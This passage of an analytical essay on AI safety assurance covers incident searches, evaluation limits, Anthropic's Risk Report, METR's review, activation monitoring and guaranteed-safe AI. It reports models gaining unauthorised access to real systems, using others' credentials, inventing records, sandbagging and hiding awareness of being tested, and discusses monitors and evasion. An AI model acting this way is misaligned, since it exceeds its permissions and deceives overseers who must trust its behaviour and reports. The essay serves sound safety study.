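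A search can also fail because it covers too little. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes evaluations in which Claude models believed, because of what they had been told, that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while preparing material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, staff found a fourth incident in a set of relevant transcripts that the search had missed.

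Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

That is reassuring, but four successes are a small test of a search method. If the method finds a share q of such incidents, its chance of finding all four is q⁴, which is 5% when q is about 0.47. At 95% confidence, the result is therefore compatible with a method that misses about half of them. All four also came from evaluations built by the same partner, so they are weak evidence of how well the search would detect a different kind of incident. A Claude model reviewing other Claude models' transcripts may also share some of their blind spots.

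Models that recognise a test are harder to evaluate. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic is concerned its models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe. A model might also sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability.

OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though one might expect models to behave better when they know they are being tested. Models with better test results still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models. They were less useful for estimating how often any one model would misbehave, which a developer needs to know before releasing it.

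### Showing that failures are rare

No one can safely rely on a system's robustness without assurance. A sign reader that fails once in ten million uses is very robust, but without evidence of that rate, the manufacturer, regulator and driver have no good reason to trust it more than one that fails once in ten thousand.

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of sufficiently dangerous systems to bear the burden of proof. They compare AI with bridge building, where about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release but missed weaknesses that let users get around its safety measures within a day.

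They also slightly overstate what testing can do. In their example, a driverless car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, and they conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. By the calculation behind the rule of three, the test supports that conclusion with only about 63% confidence. They are right that the result may not last, which is the larger difficulty. If human drivers learn that driverless cars always give way and start cutting in front of them, traffic will no longer be like it was during the test.

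Rare failures in AI agents are hard to measure in the same way. OpenAI acknowledges that some may not appear in routine use, so it gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for them. The auditors change the task, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones. Developers can use these findings to repair models, but not to estimate how often the failures occur.

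Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues for safety without being able to prove it. It combines claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across most situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment that appears only in some situations. This last kind of misalignment is closely related to a rare failure, and Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that it may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low in February to low.

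In October, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

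That reason for low risk may not apply to the next, more capable model. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. The veto would be a reason to doubt a very favorable review, but it hardly weakens the criticisms that Anthropic allowed METR to publish.

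Interpretability could supply evidence that doesn't depend on a model's behaviour in tests. In 2018 many researchers hoped for a full account of how a network reaches its answers. Anthropic's interpretability team has since shifted from that aim towards work likely to help with safety within about 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier (Smith, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

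One motive Lindsey gives is that written reasoning is becoming less valuable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its thinking, so a monitor that reads only the text has less information. The alternative is to monitor the activations, the numbers inside the network.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for translating activations into ordinary language. One language model describes an activation, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which that model believed it was being tested but did not mention it.

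The training objective does not require the descriptions to be true. A misleading description scores just as well if the second model can reconstruct the activation from it, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools of this kind, but Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defence. These monitors would also need testing on unfamiliar activations and on models that have learned to evade them.

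### Guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to combine the three parts of safety in what they call guaranteed-safe AI. The colleagues include Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Christian Szegedy, who helped discover small adversarial changes to pictures. A guaranteed-safe system has three components besides the AI itself. The safety specification defines acceptable effects mathematically. The world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that other people can check.

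For example, the specification might require a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour to stop within 30 metres of detecting a stop sign. Suppose the world model assumes that the brakes can always slow the car by at least 5 metres per second every second. If v is the speed in metres per second, a is the deceleration and the brakes act immediately, the stopping distance is at most

v²/(2a) = 13.9²/10 ≈ 19 metres

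so the verifier can certify that the car meets the specification. Unlike a test score, this result covers every case that the world model allows, however rare.

The obvious objection is that the guarantee is only as good as the world model. On ice the car might manage a deceleration of only 1 metre per second every second, and it would then need about 96 metres. The proof would still be valid, and the car would be in the middle of the junction. In general, if the verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most ε according to the world model, and the model's probability for any event differs from the true one by at most δ, then the true probability of harm is at most

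ε + δ

A proof with ε equal to one in a billion is worth little if δ could be one in a thousand.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this objection. They want the world model to represent uncertainty, to cover every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. If the car's world model allows for ice, the verifier will reject a speed of 50 kilometres an hour, because on ice the car can stop within 30 metres only from about 28 kilometres an hour or less. A cautious world model therefore makes the guarantee more trustworthy but forces the car to drive more slowly. The engineers could let the car measure the road's grip and adjust its speed, but then the guarantee would depend on that measurement.

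Perception is much harder to model than braking. The calculation begins when the car detects the sign, so it leaves out the possibility that snow or tape will prevent detection. To include it, the world model would have to describe how snow, tape and low sun affect the pixels, and the verifier would have to show that the sign reader works correctly under all of these conditions. The certificates for small changes to pictures avoid this difficulty by assuming a very simple world in which an attacker can make only those changes.

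The specification can also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm and causation are hard to define formally, and suggest using several specifications at once. Their approach looks promising for a system with a narrow task in a well-understood setting, such as controlling brakes. But an assistant that can write to anyone about anything would need a world model detailed enough to predict harm, and that model may be harder to build and check than the assistant itself.

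But the objection also applies to ordinary testing, which assumes that test data and real-world inputs come from the same distribution, often without anyone writing this down. A world model's assumptions are written down, so someone who knows about icy roads can read them and object before the car is on sale. This is an advantage even when the proof covers only part of the system.

### Whether the overlap is a defect

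A paper on reward models can reasonably count as work on both specification and robustness. Such work can use what specification researchers know about how a score can differ from what people want, along with robustness researchers' methods of searching for inputs where it does. This overlap is hardly a defect in Ortega and Maini's division, which they offered only as a useful way to sort research.

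The overlap between robustness, specification and assurance becomes a problem when a company uses these categories to assign responsibility. One team may treat poisoned labels as a security matter while another assumes that whoever wrote the specification has checked the data. The overlap also makes incident counts hard to compare. If one company files the false police tip under specification and another would have filed it under robustness, comparing their totals mostly shows how they classify incidents.

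It is therefore better for an incident report to record what people specified, what changed and who could have noticed, and to add a category later if anyone needs it. Exame reports that after the police tip, Anthropic restricted internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its controls worked. That was a sensible precaution whether the fault lay in the instructions, the model or the monitoring.
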